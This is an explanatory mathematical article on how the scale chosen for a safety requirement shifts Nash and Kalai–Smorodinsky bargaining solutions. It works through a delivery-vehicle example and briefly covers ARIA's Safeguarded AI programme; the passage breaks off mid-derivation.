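# How the scale used for a safety requirement changes Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining outcomes

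## The two bargaining rules and the changes of scale they ignore

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies parties who can all gain from an agreement but disagree about which one to make. Its cooperative branch uses a rule to pick one outcome, based on the outcomes the parties could reach together and what each gets if the talks fail, without modeling the offers and counter-offers. The two best-known rules come from Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) and Kalai and Smorodinsky's *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975).

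Both rules require each party's interest to be expressed as a number. The choice of number seems obvious for a firm's profit, which is an amount of money, but it is harder for safety. An engineer can describe the same reliability as 99.9% success, one failure in a thousand, "three nines", odds of 999 to 1, or a distance from the point where the system breaks. All of these rank policies in the same order from less safe to safer, but switching from one to another sometimes changes which policy the rules choose. An exact test identifies which switches leave the choice unchanged.

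### The problem and the two solutions

In the survey chapter *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, Kıbrıs (2008) describes how a researcher turns a real negotiation into a problem that a bargaining rule can handle. The researcher lists the possible agreements, works out what disagreement would lead to, gives each party a utility function, and represents each outcome as a point whose coordinates are the parties' utilities. The resulting bargaining problem consists of a set S of utility pairs (or tuples, with more parties) and a disagreement point d, which gives each party's utility if they don't agree. An agreement needs everyone's consent, so any party can bring about d by refusing.

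A bargaining rule uses only S and d, so two disputes with the same S and d get the same answer, whether they concern import tariffs or delivery vehicles. Economists call this feature welfarism, and Kıbrıs notes that it has drawn criticism. Scales matter so much here because the rule's only inputs are numbers.

Write u₁ and u₂ for the two parties' utilities under some policy, and d₁ and d₂ for their utilities at disagreement. The Nash solution is the feasible outcome, among those that leave nobody below disagreement, that maximises the product of the gains:

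(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

The product is zero if either party gains nothing. At the maximum, a small policy change that raises one party's gain by 1% must cut the other's by about 1%.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution needs one more ingredient, the ideal point. Party i's ideal value Iᵢ is the most it could get while no other party falls below its disagreement value. Different parties usually reach their ideal values under different policies, so nobody can deliver the ideal point as a whole. It serves as a yardstick. Dividing a party's gain by its largest possible gain yields the normalised gain,

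(uᵢ − dᵢ) / (Iᵢ − dᵢ),

which runs from 0 at disagreement to 1 at the ideal. The rule picks the efficient outcome at which every party has the same normalised gain. On a graph, that is the point where a straight line from d towards the ideal point leaves the feasible set.

Each rule is the only one that satisfies a certain short list of axioms. Nash's list has four:

- Pareto optimality: no available alternative is better for one party and worse for none.
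- Symmetry: if swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal utilities.
- Scale invariance: a change of unit or zero in anyone's utility does not change the chosen policy.
- Contraction independence: if some of the options that the rule did not choose disappear, the choice stays the same.

Kalai and Smorodinsky kept the first three of Nash's axioms and replaced the fourth with individual monotonicity. Under that axiom, a party never does worse when the feasible set grows, provided the other parties' ideal values stay the same. The two rules therefore differ in the fourth axiom, but both satisfy scale invariance.

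One can read either rule as a prediction or as a recommendation. Nash meant his as a prediction of what two highly rational bargainers would agree on. Reading the rule as a recommendation, as an arbitrator would, suits someone who has to set a safety parameter on behalf of people who disagree.

### Why unit and zero drop out, and a bend does not

Take party i's utility uᵢ and replace it with aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ is a positive constant and bᵢ is any constant. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. It changes the unit (through aᵢ) and the zero (through bᵢ) and nothing else. The disagreement value goes through the same formula, so the party's gain becomes

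(aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ) − (aᵢdᵢ + bᵢ) = aᵢ(uᵢ − dᵢ).

The constant bᵢ cancels. The Nash product is multiplied by a₁a₂, which is the same for every policy, so the same policy still comes first. In the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the ideal value is rescaled too, so the normalised gain becomes aᵢ(uᵢ − dᵢ) divided by aᵢ(Iᵢ − dᵢ). The aᵢ cancels, so every policy's normalised gains stay the same. *Bargaining*, a set of lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London, proves the Nash result in the same way.

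Now put party 1's utility through an increasing function φ that is curved. The party still ranks all policies as it did. Its gain becomes φ(u₁) − φ(d₁), which equals

m(u₁) × (u₁ − d₁),

where m(u₁) is the average slope of φ between d₁ and u₁. On a straight scale the average slope is the same everywhere, namely a₁, and the proof goes through. On a bent scale it takes one value at one policy and another value at the next, so nobody can pull it out of the product as a common factor. The Nash rule ends up maximising a different quantity. In the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule the normalised gain picks up a factor of m(u₁)/m(I₁), which equals 1 at the ideal value but in general nowhere else.

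The same expression shows which way the outcome moves. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as it rises, m is smallest at the policies party 1 likes best. This lowers the Nash product at those policies relative to other policies, so the Nash solution shifts against party 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also shifts against party 1, because m(u₁)/m(I₁) is above 1 at every policy short of party 1's ideal. Party 1 therefore counts as closer to full satisfaction than it did before, and the rule selects a policy that gives it less. A convex φ, which steepens as it rises, shifts both solutions in party 1's favor.

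In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff t between 0 and 1, which the candidate will charge on imports from the Union. The Union's utility is 1 − t, the candidate's is t, and both get zero if the accession talks collapse. Both rules give t = 1/2. Doubling the Union's utility to 2(1 − t) changes neither outcome. Replacing the candidate's utility with the square root of t keeps its ranking of tariffs the same, but lowers the Nash solution to t = 1/3 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 0.38.

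This gives a party a reason to misreport its utility function. Under the Nash rule, when the parties announce their utility functions and everyone knows how each party ranks the outcomes, each does best to declare the least concave function that fits its known ranking, whatever the other declares. Kıbrıs credits this result to Crawford and Varian in 1979.

### The utilities Nash had in mind

The square root in the tariff example is more than a matter of notation. It describes a candidate country that dislikes gambles, one that would accept a tariff somewhat below the average of a lottery in order to avoid the lottery. For bargainers like these the curvature of the utility function is a fact about them, and a rule that responds to it is responding to something real. (Whether it should reward the bolder party is another matter.)

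The idea goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which Nash summarises before he gets to bargaining. His example is a Mr Smith who may be certain of a new Buick tomorrow, or certain of a Cadillac, or may face a coin toss between the two. Suppose that Smith can compare any two such prospects and that his comparisons are consistent: if he prefers A to B and B to C, he prefers A to C. Suppose further that some lottery between the best and the worst of three prospects is exactly as good to him as the middle one, and that he never minds swapping one part of a lottery for something he likes equally well. Then there is a function u that ranks prospects as Smith does and has the property

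u(A with probability p, otherwise B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B).

This is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Its expected value ranks lotteries as the person does.

One can measure Smith's utility, at least in principle, by assigning 0 to his worst prospect and 1 to his best. The utility of anything in between is the probability p at which he is indifferent between having it for certain and a lottery that gives him the best prospect with probability p and the worst otherwise. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, which is why Nash says that au + b serves as well as u when a is positive. If φ(u) also made the utility of each lottery equal to its expected utility, then φ(p) = p·φ(1) + (1 − p)·φ(0), which is linear in p. Ranking lotteries by the expected value of a nonlinear φ(u) would therefore get some of Smith's preferences wrong.

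The assumption fits the axiom because Smith's choices among lotteries fix his numbers except for their unit and zero, which are the only things a scale-invariant rule ignores. The assumption also gave Nash a convex set of utility pairs, because the bargainers can agree to toss a coin between two agreements.

If there are no lotteries and we know only the order in which a party ranks outcomes, every increasing function of its utility describes its preferences equally well. Kıbrıs points out that scale invariance must then be replaced by a stronger axiom, invariance under all increasing functions, which neither rule satisfies. Textbook explanations can blur this distinction. The notes in *Bargaining* justify affine invariance by saying that payoffs only represent "underlying ordinal preferences", but that reason, if it held, would require the stronger axiom and rule out the solution the notes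 go on to derive. *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution* (Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra, 1992) questions the usual reading of the solution and extends it to a family of preferences over lotteries that do not follow the von Neumann–Morgenstern assumptions.

Suppose a party bargaining over a safety requirement cares only about whether a single mission succeeds. If success has value 1 and failure has value 0, the expected utility of a policy is its probability of success, so that probability is the party's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, up to the choice of unit and zero. The number of nines is not a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for this party, because the number of nines for a gamble between policies can differ from the average of their nines. For example, a coin toss between a policy with 90% reliability (one nine) and a policy with 99.9% (three nines) has a failure probability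 of 0.0505, which is about 1.3 nines, while the average of one and three is two.

### How the question reached AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a research funder created by an Act of the UK Parliament. Through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, it set out to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that check the behaviour of other AI systems against a mathematical model and a safety specification. A specification has to state how much risk is acceptable, and people differ about that. In *Safeguarded AI*, its call for proposals of 15 October 2024, ARIA therefore asked for "quantitative bargaining solutions" that could deal with "irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences". It offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months.

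ARIA's call gave as examples a method for combining several "reach-avoid" specifications (get to the goal, stay out of the bad states on the way) into one score for a system's whole path, and a way to search the efficient policies with reinforcement learning for the one that carries out a bargaining solution. ARIA also wanted tools for eliciting societal risk curves, which plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. Engineers normally draw these curves on logarithmic axes, whereas a specification for a controller is more likely to be a plain upper bound on a probability. A bargaining rule that took inputs from both would mix scales in a way that the affine proof does not cover.

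ARIA later funded six teams under this heading, all listed on its *Safeguarded AI* page. The project closest to the bargaining item is on aggregating safety preferences through social choice theory, led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick. It aims to elicit and combine stakeholders' views on acceptable risk thresholds.

ARIA then narrowed the programme because, it said, frontier AI had advanced faster than it had projected. It cancelled the machine-learning arm, moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and formal verification, and turned the applications arm towards cybersecurity. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 version of the programme's thesis, programme director Nora Ammann still lists quantitative bargaining solutions among the open problems, along with the harder case in which information about people's risk attitudes is incomplete.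 But the call has closed and the money for that technical area is committed, so research on bargaining continues in work ARIA has already funded, and new teams cannot apply. The latest funding, £22 million for eight projects according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, goes to proofs about production software and hardware.

Outside ARIA, the 2026 paper *Bargaining Over Bias* proposes applying the Nash solution to the parameters of an AI system. It notes that designers almost always set fairness parameters alone, and suggests a contract with three negotiable terms: a fairness threshold, a weight on harm, and an accuracy budget. The paper compares four negotiation protocols in a simulation with 20 artificial stakeholders over 150 rounds. The stakeholders reached agreement in every round under a hybrid protocol, which narrows the range by taking medians and then applies Nash bargaining,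 but never under a protocol that required unanimity. Their satisfaction scores totaled 4.06 under the hybrid and 2.54 under Nash bargaining alone.

That last comparison is weaker than it looks. The Nash solution maximises the product of gains, so it is unsurprising that another solution gives a higher sum. The sum also depends on the units used, since multiplying one stakeholder's score by ten makes that stakeholder dominate the total. The agreement rates do not have this problem, although they too come from simulated agents, not people.

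Other researchers prefer voting to bargaining. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) go through the stages of building a machine-learning system and identify where affected people could have a say. One such point is the choice of training objectives, where accuracy, safety, fairness and cost conflict. They judge the procedures by standards from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

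### A delivery vehicle with a caution setting

A small example makes it possible to follow one policy choice from scale to scale. A delivery vehicle has a caution setting t that runs from 0 to 1. The more cautious the setting, the less often the vehicle fails and the less useful it is to the company that operates it. The probability of failure on a mission is

q = 0.1 − 0.099t,

so it falls from one in ten at t = 0 to one in a thousand at t = 1. The operator's benefit is 1 − t. On the other side of the table sits a safety party, say a regulator or a residents' group, that cares only about the vehicle's reliability. If the two cannot agree, the vehicle keeps its old controller, which fails on one mission in ten and brings the operator no benefit. Each value of t is a definite setting that the vehicle uses on every mission. The parties choose one setting and do not draw lots between several.

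Let the safety party's utility be the probability of success, 1 − q. This is 0.9 + 0.099t, and at disagreement it is 0.9, so the safety party's gain is 0.099t. The operator's gain is 1 − t. The Nash product is

0.099t(1 − t).

It is 0.0186 at both t = 0.25 and t = 0.75, and reaches its maximum of 0.0248 at t = 0.5.

For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the safety party's ideal is t = 1, where it gains 0.099 and the operator gets only its disagreement payoff. The operator's ideal is t = 0, where it gains 1 and the vehicle is as reliable as it was with the old controller. The normalised gains are therefore t for the safety party and 1 − t for the operator. They are equal at t = 0.5, where the failure probability is q = 0.0505, or about one mission in twenty. The two rules agree because the trade-off between the parties is a straight line on this scale, and both rules give each party half of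 its ideal gain.

Some changes of scale don't affect this result. If the safety party reports its success rate as a percentage, its gain is 9.9t. If it uses expected failures per thousand missions, negated so that higher is better, its utility is −100 + 99t and its gain is 99t. Both scales are positive affine transformations of the success probability, so the two rules still choose t = 0.5.

The two rules do not ignore other ways of writing the requirement. An encoding is any increasing function that converts the probability of success into the number used in the bargaining. The table compares five common encodings with the probability itself. The margin in the last row is the number of standard deviations between the vehicle's average state and the point of failure, assuming the state is normally distributed; Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The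 final column shows how much of each scale's increase from 90% to 99.9% reliability occurs between 90% and 99%.

| Encoding | Formula | At 90% | At 99% | At 99.9% | Distance covered at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 1 − q | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 91% |
| Logarithm of success | ln(1 − q) | −0.1054 | −0.0101 | −0.0010 | 91% |
| Nines | −log₁₀ q | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| Log-odds | ln((1 − q)/q) | 2.20 | 4.60 | 6.91 | 51% |
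| Odds | (1 − q)/q | 9 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Margin | Φ⁻¹(1 − q) | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 | 58% |

That distance runs from the safety party's disagreement value to its ideal value, so the final column also gives the party's normalised gain at 99% reliability. A positive affine transformation would leave that figure unchanged. It is nearly the same in the first two rows, at 90.9% and 91.3%, but drops by a factor of ten between success probability and odds.

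## Logarithms of success and of failure

On the probability scale, the vehicle's operator and its safety party settle on a caution setting of t = 0.5. The safety party's normalised gain at setting t is denoted a(t). On the probability scale a(t) = t, a straight line from 0 to 1. Encoding the probability on another scale turns this line into a curve with the same endpoints. The operator's normalised gain is 1 − t on every scale, so only the shape of a(t) can change the bargaining outcome.

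### Which way a bend pushes the outcome

The average-slope formula implies that a concave encoding disadvantages the party that uses it. We can locate the new outcome using the vehicle's curve. Reliability increases linearly with t, so a concave encoding makes a(t) concave, and therefore a(t) > t everywhere between the endpoints.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks the setting where the safety party's normalised gain, a(t), equals the operator's, 1 − t. At t = 0.5 the safety party's gain is already larger, so the two must be equal at some lower t.

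The Nash rule maximises a(t)(1 − t). Setting the derivative to zero gives

a′(t)/a(t) = 1/(1 − t).

At the Nash solution, a′(t)/a(t) = 1/(1 − t), which means that a 1% gain for one party comes with a loss of about 1% for the other. Because a is concave and starts at zero, its average slope up to t exceeds its slope at t, so a(t)/t > a′(t), or a′(t)/a(t) < 1/t. Therefore 1/(1 − t) < 1/t, so t must be below 0.5.

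With a convex encoding every inequality flips, and both rules choose a t above 0.5. (The Nash product is zero at t = 0 and t = 1, so its maximum lies in between and the derivative condition still holds there.)

The size of the shift is easy to see with power functions. In *Bargaining via Weber's law*, Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024) consider two parties who split a resource, where one party's utility is its share raised to the power α and the other's is its share raised to the power β. The Nash solution gives the first party a fraction α/(α + β) of the resource. If the vehicle's safety party has a(t) = t^α and the operator's scale stays linear (β = 1), the setting is α/(α + 1), which is one third for a square root, as in the tariff example, and two thirds for a square.

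### The general theorem

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the general version in *Risk aversion and solutions to Nash's bargaining problem* (1981). They were considering people, for whom a concave transformation of utility means greater risk aversion, and they showed that such a transformation never hurts the opponent. Driesen, Perea and Peters note in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with loss aversion* (2009) that the result holds for both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

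*Risk sensitivity, independence of irrelevant alternatives and continuity of bargaining solutions* (de Koster, Peters and colleagues, 1983) gives a short proof, without calculus, that a concave bend in party 2's scale cannot leave party 1 worse off under the Nash solution. Suppose it did. Choose the unit and zero of the bent scale so that it agrees with the old scale at two points: party 2's disagreement value and party 2's old-scale value for the new agreement. Between those points the bent scale lies on or above the old one because it is concave, so all the old utility pairs on the frontier between the old outcome and the new one are still feasible after the bend. Now consider the smaller problem made up of those pairs, the disagreement point and all mixtures of these points. It is contained in both the original problem and the bent one, and it includes both outcomes. By contraction independence,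 each outcome must be its unique solution, which is a contradiction because the outcomes differ.

A rule can ignore unit and zero without responding to bends in this way. De Koster and colleagues construct an efficient, continuous, scale-invariant rule under which a concave bend in party 2's utility leaves party 1 worse off. Conversely, Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler also show that an efficient rule that never lets a concave bend hurt the opponent must ignore unit and zero. This is because a change of unit and zero is (weakly) concave and so is its reversal, so the opponent can't lose from either and its payoff must stay the same.

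The theorem does not always hold, even for people. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, find that when an agreement might leave a player worse off than no agreement, the more risk averse player has to be offered better terms to compensate for the risk. This does not arise for the delivery vehicle, because every setting is at least as reliable as the old controller, but it would if the new controller might turn out worse. In a model that specifies the bargainers' moves, Osborne finds that one side's greater risk aversion can make the other side worse off.

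The term "risk averse" can also mislead when applied to encodings. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, use Yaari's dual theory of choice, in which a person's attitude to risk transforms the probabilities and leaves the payoffs unchanged. In that theory, a mission worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails has the value g(p), where p is the probability of success, and the person is risk averse when g is convex. An encoding is a function of this kind. A safety party with a convex encoding therefore appears risk seeking if we read the encoding as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility over settings, and risk averse if we read it in Yaari's way. The bargaining outcome is the same under both readings. Driesen and colleagues report a matching result by Köbberling and Peters that, under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a party benefits from facing an opponent who is more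 risk averse in utility or less risk averse in probability.

### The logarithm of success

If a system works only when several independent parts all work, its success probability is the product of theirs, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. That is a good reason to keep records in ln p. Suppose the safety party brings those records to the table. Its normalised gain is

a = ln(p/0.9) / ln(0.999/0.9).

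The logarithm of the success probability p is concave in p, so the outcomes under both rules must move towards the operator, but the shift is small. The Nash condition becomes 0.999 − p = p ln(p/0.9), which gives p = 0.9488. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution differs from this by less than 0.00001. Both give a failure probability of about 0.0511, compared with 0.0505 on the plain probability scale, a difference of less than one failure in a thousand missions.

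The logarithm is nearly straight between 90% and 99.9% reliability, where its slope, 1/p, falls only from 1.11 to 1.00, so using it makes almost no difference to the outcome. For a vehicle whose success probability ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the slope would fall from 10 to 1.11. Both rules would then choose p = 0.5 on the probability scale, but on the logarithmic scale the Nash solution would be p = 0.384 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution p = 0.398. The safety party would therefore lose more than ten percentage points of success under either rule.

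The effect of taking logs depends on how much the logarithm's slope changes between the disagreement point and the ideal point.

### Nines and log-odds

The number of nines is also a logarithm, but it is the negative logarithm of the failure probability, −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This reverses the effect because the function is convex in p. Its slope is a hundred times steeper at 99.9% reliability than at 90%.

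In *Nines of safety* (2021), the mathematician Terence Tao proposed using nines to measure everyday risks. One reason he gives is that nines make success rates easier to compare. Rates of 98% and 99% look alike but differ by 0.3 nines, since the failure rate halves, while 50% and 51% differ by only about 0.01. Another is that an independent precaution that stops 90% of failures adds one nine, whatever the system's reliability was before. These are good reasons for an engineer to use nines, but they don't establish that the step from two nines to three is worth as much to anybody as the step from one to two, which a bargaining rule assumes if it takes nines as utilities.

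With nines as the safety party's utility, the Nash product is proportional to

ln(0.1/q) × (q − 0.001),

where q is the failure probability and q − 0.001 is the operator's gain up to a change of unit. The maximum satisfies ln(0.1/q) = 1 − 0.001/q, which gives q = 0.0378. For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the two normalised gains have to be equal:

ln(0.1/q) / ln(100) = (q − 0.001)/0.099,

and so q = 0.0282.

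Log-odds give nearly the same answers. The log-odds of success are ln(1 − q) − ln q. The second term is the number of nines in another unit, and the first is the logarithm of success, which is almost flat in this range and shifts the outcome slightly towards the operator. *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a survey of industry safety thresholds, converts everything to base-10 log-odds and notes that rounding them towards zero gives roughly the number of nines. Its figures show why people who work with rare failures like such scales. In US airliner guidance, for example, minor failures fall between −3 and −5 per flight-hour and catastrophic ones have to stay below −9.

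| Safety party's scale | Nash: setting t | Nash: failures per 1,000 missions | Kalai–Smorodinsky: setting t | Kalai–Smorodinsky: failures per 1,000 missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 0.500 | 50.5 | 0.500 | 50.5 |
| Logarithm of success | 0.493 | 51.2 | 0.493 | 51.1 |
| Log-odds | 0.619 | 38.8 | 0.719 | 28.8 |
| Nines | 0.629 | 37.8 | 0.725 | 28.2 |

For the same vehicle, measuring safety in nines instead of successes cuts the agreed failure rate by a quarter under one bargaining rule and by almost half under the other.

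### Why the two rules part

At the Nash solution on nines, the safety party gets 21% of its largest possible gain and the operator gets 37%. A little more caution would reduce the operator's gain by a larger proportion than it would increase the safety party's. The Nash solution depends on these rates of change at the solution point. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution involves more caution and gives both parties the same percentage of their largest possible gains, about 27%, so it depends on how far away the ideal point is.

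If we improve only the most cautious setting, t = 1, the old controller still fails one time in ten. The failure probability still falls linearly as t rises, but it reaches a lower minimum at t = 1.

| Failure probability at t = 1 | Nash on nines: failures per 1,000 | Kalai–Smorodinsky on nines: failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| One in ten thousand | 36.9 | 22.0 |
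| One in a million | 36.8 | 15.9 |
| One in a billion | 36.8 | 11.7 |

As the floor approaches zero, the Nash product approaches q ln(0.1/q), which is largest at q = 0.1/e, or about 0.0368. Measuring safety in nines therefore cannot push the Nash solution in this example below the initial failure probability divided by e. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has no such lower limit. The safety party's largest possible gain, measured in nines, grows without limit, so any fixed failure rate yields a shrinking fraction of that gain, and the operator's fraction must shrink to match.

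Peters (2021), in *Risk aversion for losses and the Nash bargaining solution*, has a name for the property that separates them: expansion independence. Suppose a party currently gets less than its ideal value, and someone adds new options that would all give it more than that ideal. Under expansion independence the outcome stays put. The Nash solution has the property and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution lacks it. Peters works with convex problems, and the vehicle's problem in nines is not convex when each agreement is a single definite setting, but the table shows the same division. (The small movement in the Nash column comes from the operator's side. Its benefit reaches zero at t = 1, and t = 1 now stands for a slightly different failure rate.)

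When the floor is exactly zero, the number of nines is infinite. Every setting short of perfection then has a normalised gain of zero, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can be defined only as the limit of the sequence above, in which the operator gets nothing. The Nash product at t = 1 is infinity times zero, but it goes to zero as the settings approach that point, so we can exclude the point and keep the solution q = 0.1/e. The usual theorems cover neither case because they require a bounded set of utilities.

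Tao points out that nothing in practice comes with a guarantee, so one can only expect a finite number of nines. Someone then has to say how many, and the answer matters a great deal under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Lowering the floor from one in a million to one in a billion reduces the agreed failure rate by more than a quarter, even though the floor describes a setting that the parties will not use. The claimed floor is also very hard to check, since a vehicle with nine nines runs for a billion missions on average before its first failure. A safety party that wants a more cautious vehicle has a strong incentive to exaggerate how safe the vehicle could be at its most cautious setting.

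### The other end of the scale

The Nash rule pays little attention to the top of the safety party's scale. The bottom is a different story.

An example from Peters carries over directly to the vehicle. The safety party's utility stays equal to t for every setting from 0.25 upwards, but now falls five times as fast below that. The party values improvements among reasonably safe settings as before, but is much more unhappy about settings near the old controller. A party that dreads disagreement more than its opponent does will settle for less, so the Nash solution moves from t = 0.5 to t = 0.25, and the failure rate rises from about 50 to about 75 per thousand. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also moves, to t = 1/3 and 67 per thousand.

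Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show how much of the classical theorem depends on this region. They first strengthen the theorem by showing that, under the Nash rule, making a party more risk averse about outcomes no better than the one it was already getting is enough to weaken it, whatever its attitude to better outcomes. They then show that the theorem fails under both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules when the worst outcomes are left out of the comparison of risk aversion. However small the set of outcomes left out, there can be a bargainer who is more risk averse than another over all the rest but still gets more against every opponent.

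The vehicle example can be worked through with a utility function from their paper. Suppose one safety party gets nine tenths of its possible gain from the first tenth of the caution range, after which its utility rises in a straight line. Suppose another has utility √t. Among settings above t = 0.1, the first party is neutral about gambles and the second dislikes them. If the theorem held for "almost all" risks, the second party should do worse. But it does better under both rules. The first party gets t = 0.1 under either rule, with 90 failures per thousand, while the second gets t = 1/3 under Nash, with 67 failures, and t = 0.38 under Kalai–Smorodinsky, with 62. The first party does worse because it badly wants an agreement but hardly cares which one.

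Log-odds illustrate the sharpened result. They are concave in the success probability below one half and convex above it. For the unreliable vehicle, whose success probability runs from 0.1 to 0.9, the two halves are mirror images, so the midpoint of the log-odds scale is still p = 0.5 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stays there. The Nash solution falls to p = 0.43 because the scale is concave below the old outcome, and the convexity above it does not offset this.

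Logarithms of success take this to an extreme, because ln p goes to minus infinity as p goes to zero. Suppose disagreement means a system that works once in a million attempts, and the best available policy works 90% of the time. On the probability scale, both rules choose a success rate of about 45%. On the logarithmic scale, the Nash solution gives 7.4% and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution 12.8%. As the success rate under disagreement approaches zero, the rate the safety party gets also approaches zero under both rules. If disagreement means certain failure, the gains are undefined, because every policy that ever works is infinitely better than no agreement. This seems to me backwards for a safety requirement, since a scale that treats total failure as infinitely bad leads to an outcome close to total failure.

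### Adding logarithms instead

So far the logarithm has been an encoding, a number that goes into a bargaining rule. People also use logarithms without any bargaining rule in sight, by giving each policy a score equal to the sum of the log-probabilities that it meets each party's requirement. With success probabilities p₁ and p₂,

ln p₁ + ln p₂ = ln(p₁p₂),

and since the logarithm is increasing, the policy with the highest sum is also the policy with the highest product p₁p₂. That is the Nash product for parties whose utilities are their success probabilities and whose disagreement values are both zero. One person can describe the procedure as bending each party's scale and adding up the results. Another can describe it as leaving the scales alone and applying the Nash rule. They will choose the same policy every time.

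Maximising the sum of log-probabilities is the Nash rule with both disagreement probabilities set to zero, an assumption that is easy to miss. Suppose two parties have one requirement each and must choose between two policies. Policy A meets the requirements with probabilities 0.90 and 0.50, and policy B with 0.70 and 0.68. Adding probabilities favours A, by 1.40 to 1.38. Adding log-probabilities favours B, because the product is 0.476 under B and 0.450 under A. Now suppose that without an agreement the probabilities would be 0.6 and 0.2. The gains are then 0.3 and 0.3 under A, and 0.1 and 0.48 under B, so the Nash rule with this disagreement point favours A, by 0.090 to 0.048.

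The mistake is worse for the delivery vehicle. The sum of ln p for the safety party and ln(1 − t) for the operator is largest at t = 0, where the vehicle fails as often as it did with the old controller and the safety party gains nothing. The sum counts the 90% reliability that the safety party already had as a benefit of the agreement. Rausser and Simon also write the Nash objective as a sum of logarithms, but they take the logarithm of each party's utility *minus its disagreement utility*. Replacing ln p with ln(p − 0.9) makes t = 0.5 the best setting again.

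Bending the scale can also amount to changing bargaining power. De Koster and colleagues describe the rules that satisfy all of Nash's axioms except symmetry and leave nobody worse off than under disagreement. Apart from two extreme rules that each put one party's interest first, these rules maximise the product of the parties' gains, each raised to a power called its weight. If an encoding raises the safety party's gain to the power α, the ordinary Nash rule on the new scale is the weighted rule on the old one, with the safety party's weight equal to α times the operator's.

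The gain in nines is not a power of the gain in probability, but we can still find the weight that would produce the same setting. For the vehicle, bargaining in nines has the same result as bargaining in probabilities with the safety party weighted about 1.7 times as much as the operator. For the logarithm of success, the equivalent weight is 0.97 with the reliable vehicle and 0.55 with the one whose success runs from 0.1 to 0.9. An arbitrator who would refuse to give one side nearly double weight might accept the same effect as a choice of units, and could not tell from the encoding alone how much weight it implied.

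## Odds, for one party and for both

For the delivery vehicle, the odds of success, (1 − q)/q, run from 9 with the old controller to 999 at the most cautious setting. Few people describe safety in odds, but two more familiar measures give the same bargaining outcomes. The first is the average number of missions the vehicle completes before its first failure, which equals the odds if missions succeed or fail independently. The second is what engineers call "risk reduction", 1/q. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), a set of slides on an international standard for safety-related control systems, pairs each range of failure probabilities with a target risk reduction. For example, a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 corresponds to a risk reduction of 10 to 100. Risk reduction is the odds plus one, and adding a constant to a scale doesn't change the outcome under either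 bargaining rule.

For some parties, the odds are even a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. If the city withdraws the vehicle after its first failure, a party that puts equal value on every mission completed before then ranks gambles between settings by their expected odds, unlike a party that cares about only a single mission.

### The geometric mean

Write W for the worst failure probability, which the old controller has, and B for the best, which the vehicle reaches at t = 1. Here W is 0.1 and B is 0.001. The safety party's gain in odds at failure probability q is 1/q − 1/W, and its largest possible gain is 1/B − 1/W. Because W − q = (W − B)t, dividing one by the other leaves a short expression for its normalised gain:

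a = Bt/q.

The operator's normalised gain is still 1 − t, which equals (q − B)/(W − B).

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets the two equal. Written in terms of q, the condition is

B(W − q)/q = q − B,

and multiplying out by q gives q² = WB. The Nash rule maximises the product of the gains, which is proportional to

(W − q)(q − B)/q = W + B − (q + WB/q).

The two terms in the last bracket always multiply to WB, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which again means q² = WB. Both rules therefore choose

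q = √(WB),

the geometric mean of the two extremes. For the vehicle this is √(0.1 × 0.001) = 0.01, at a setting of t = 10/11, or about 0.909. The vehicle fails on one mission in a hundred, about a fifth of the 0.0505 that the same rules choose on the probability scale.

The shift is in the expected direction because odds are convex in the probability of success. Its size depends on how strongly the odds curve. Their slope is 1/q², where q is the probability of failure, so it is ten thousand times steeper at 99.9% reliability than at 90%. For nines, the factor is a hundred. Bargaining in odds gives the same result as applying the Nash rule to probabilities with ten times as much weight on the safety party, compared with 1.7 times for nines.

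At the agreed setting, the operator keeps one eleventh of its largest possible gain. The safety party also gets one eleventh of its largest possible gain when measured in odds, because its odds rise from 9 to 99 out of a possible 999. The split is equal under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule only because the safety party's gain is measured this way; measured in probability, its share is ten elevenths.

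### Why the two rules agree

Nines pulled the two rules apart, while odds keep them together. The reason is visible in the frontier, the curve of normalised gains that the parties can reach. Call the operator's normalised gain g, so that t = 1 − g. Substituting this into a = Bt/q and rearranging gives, for the vehicle,

a + g + 99ag = 1.

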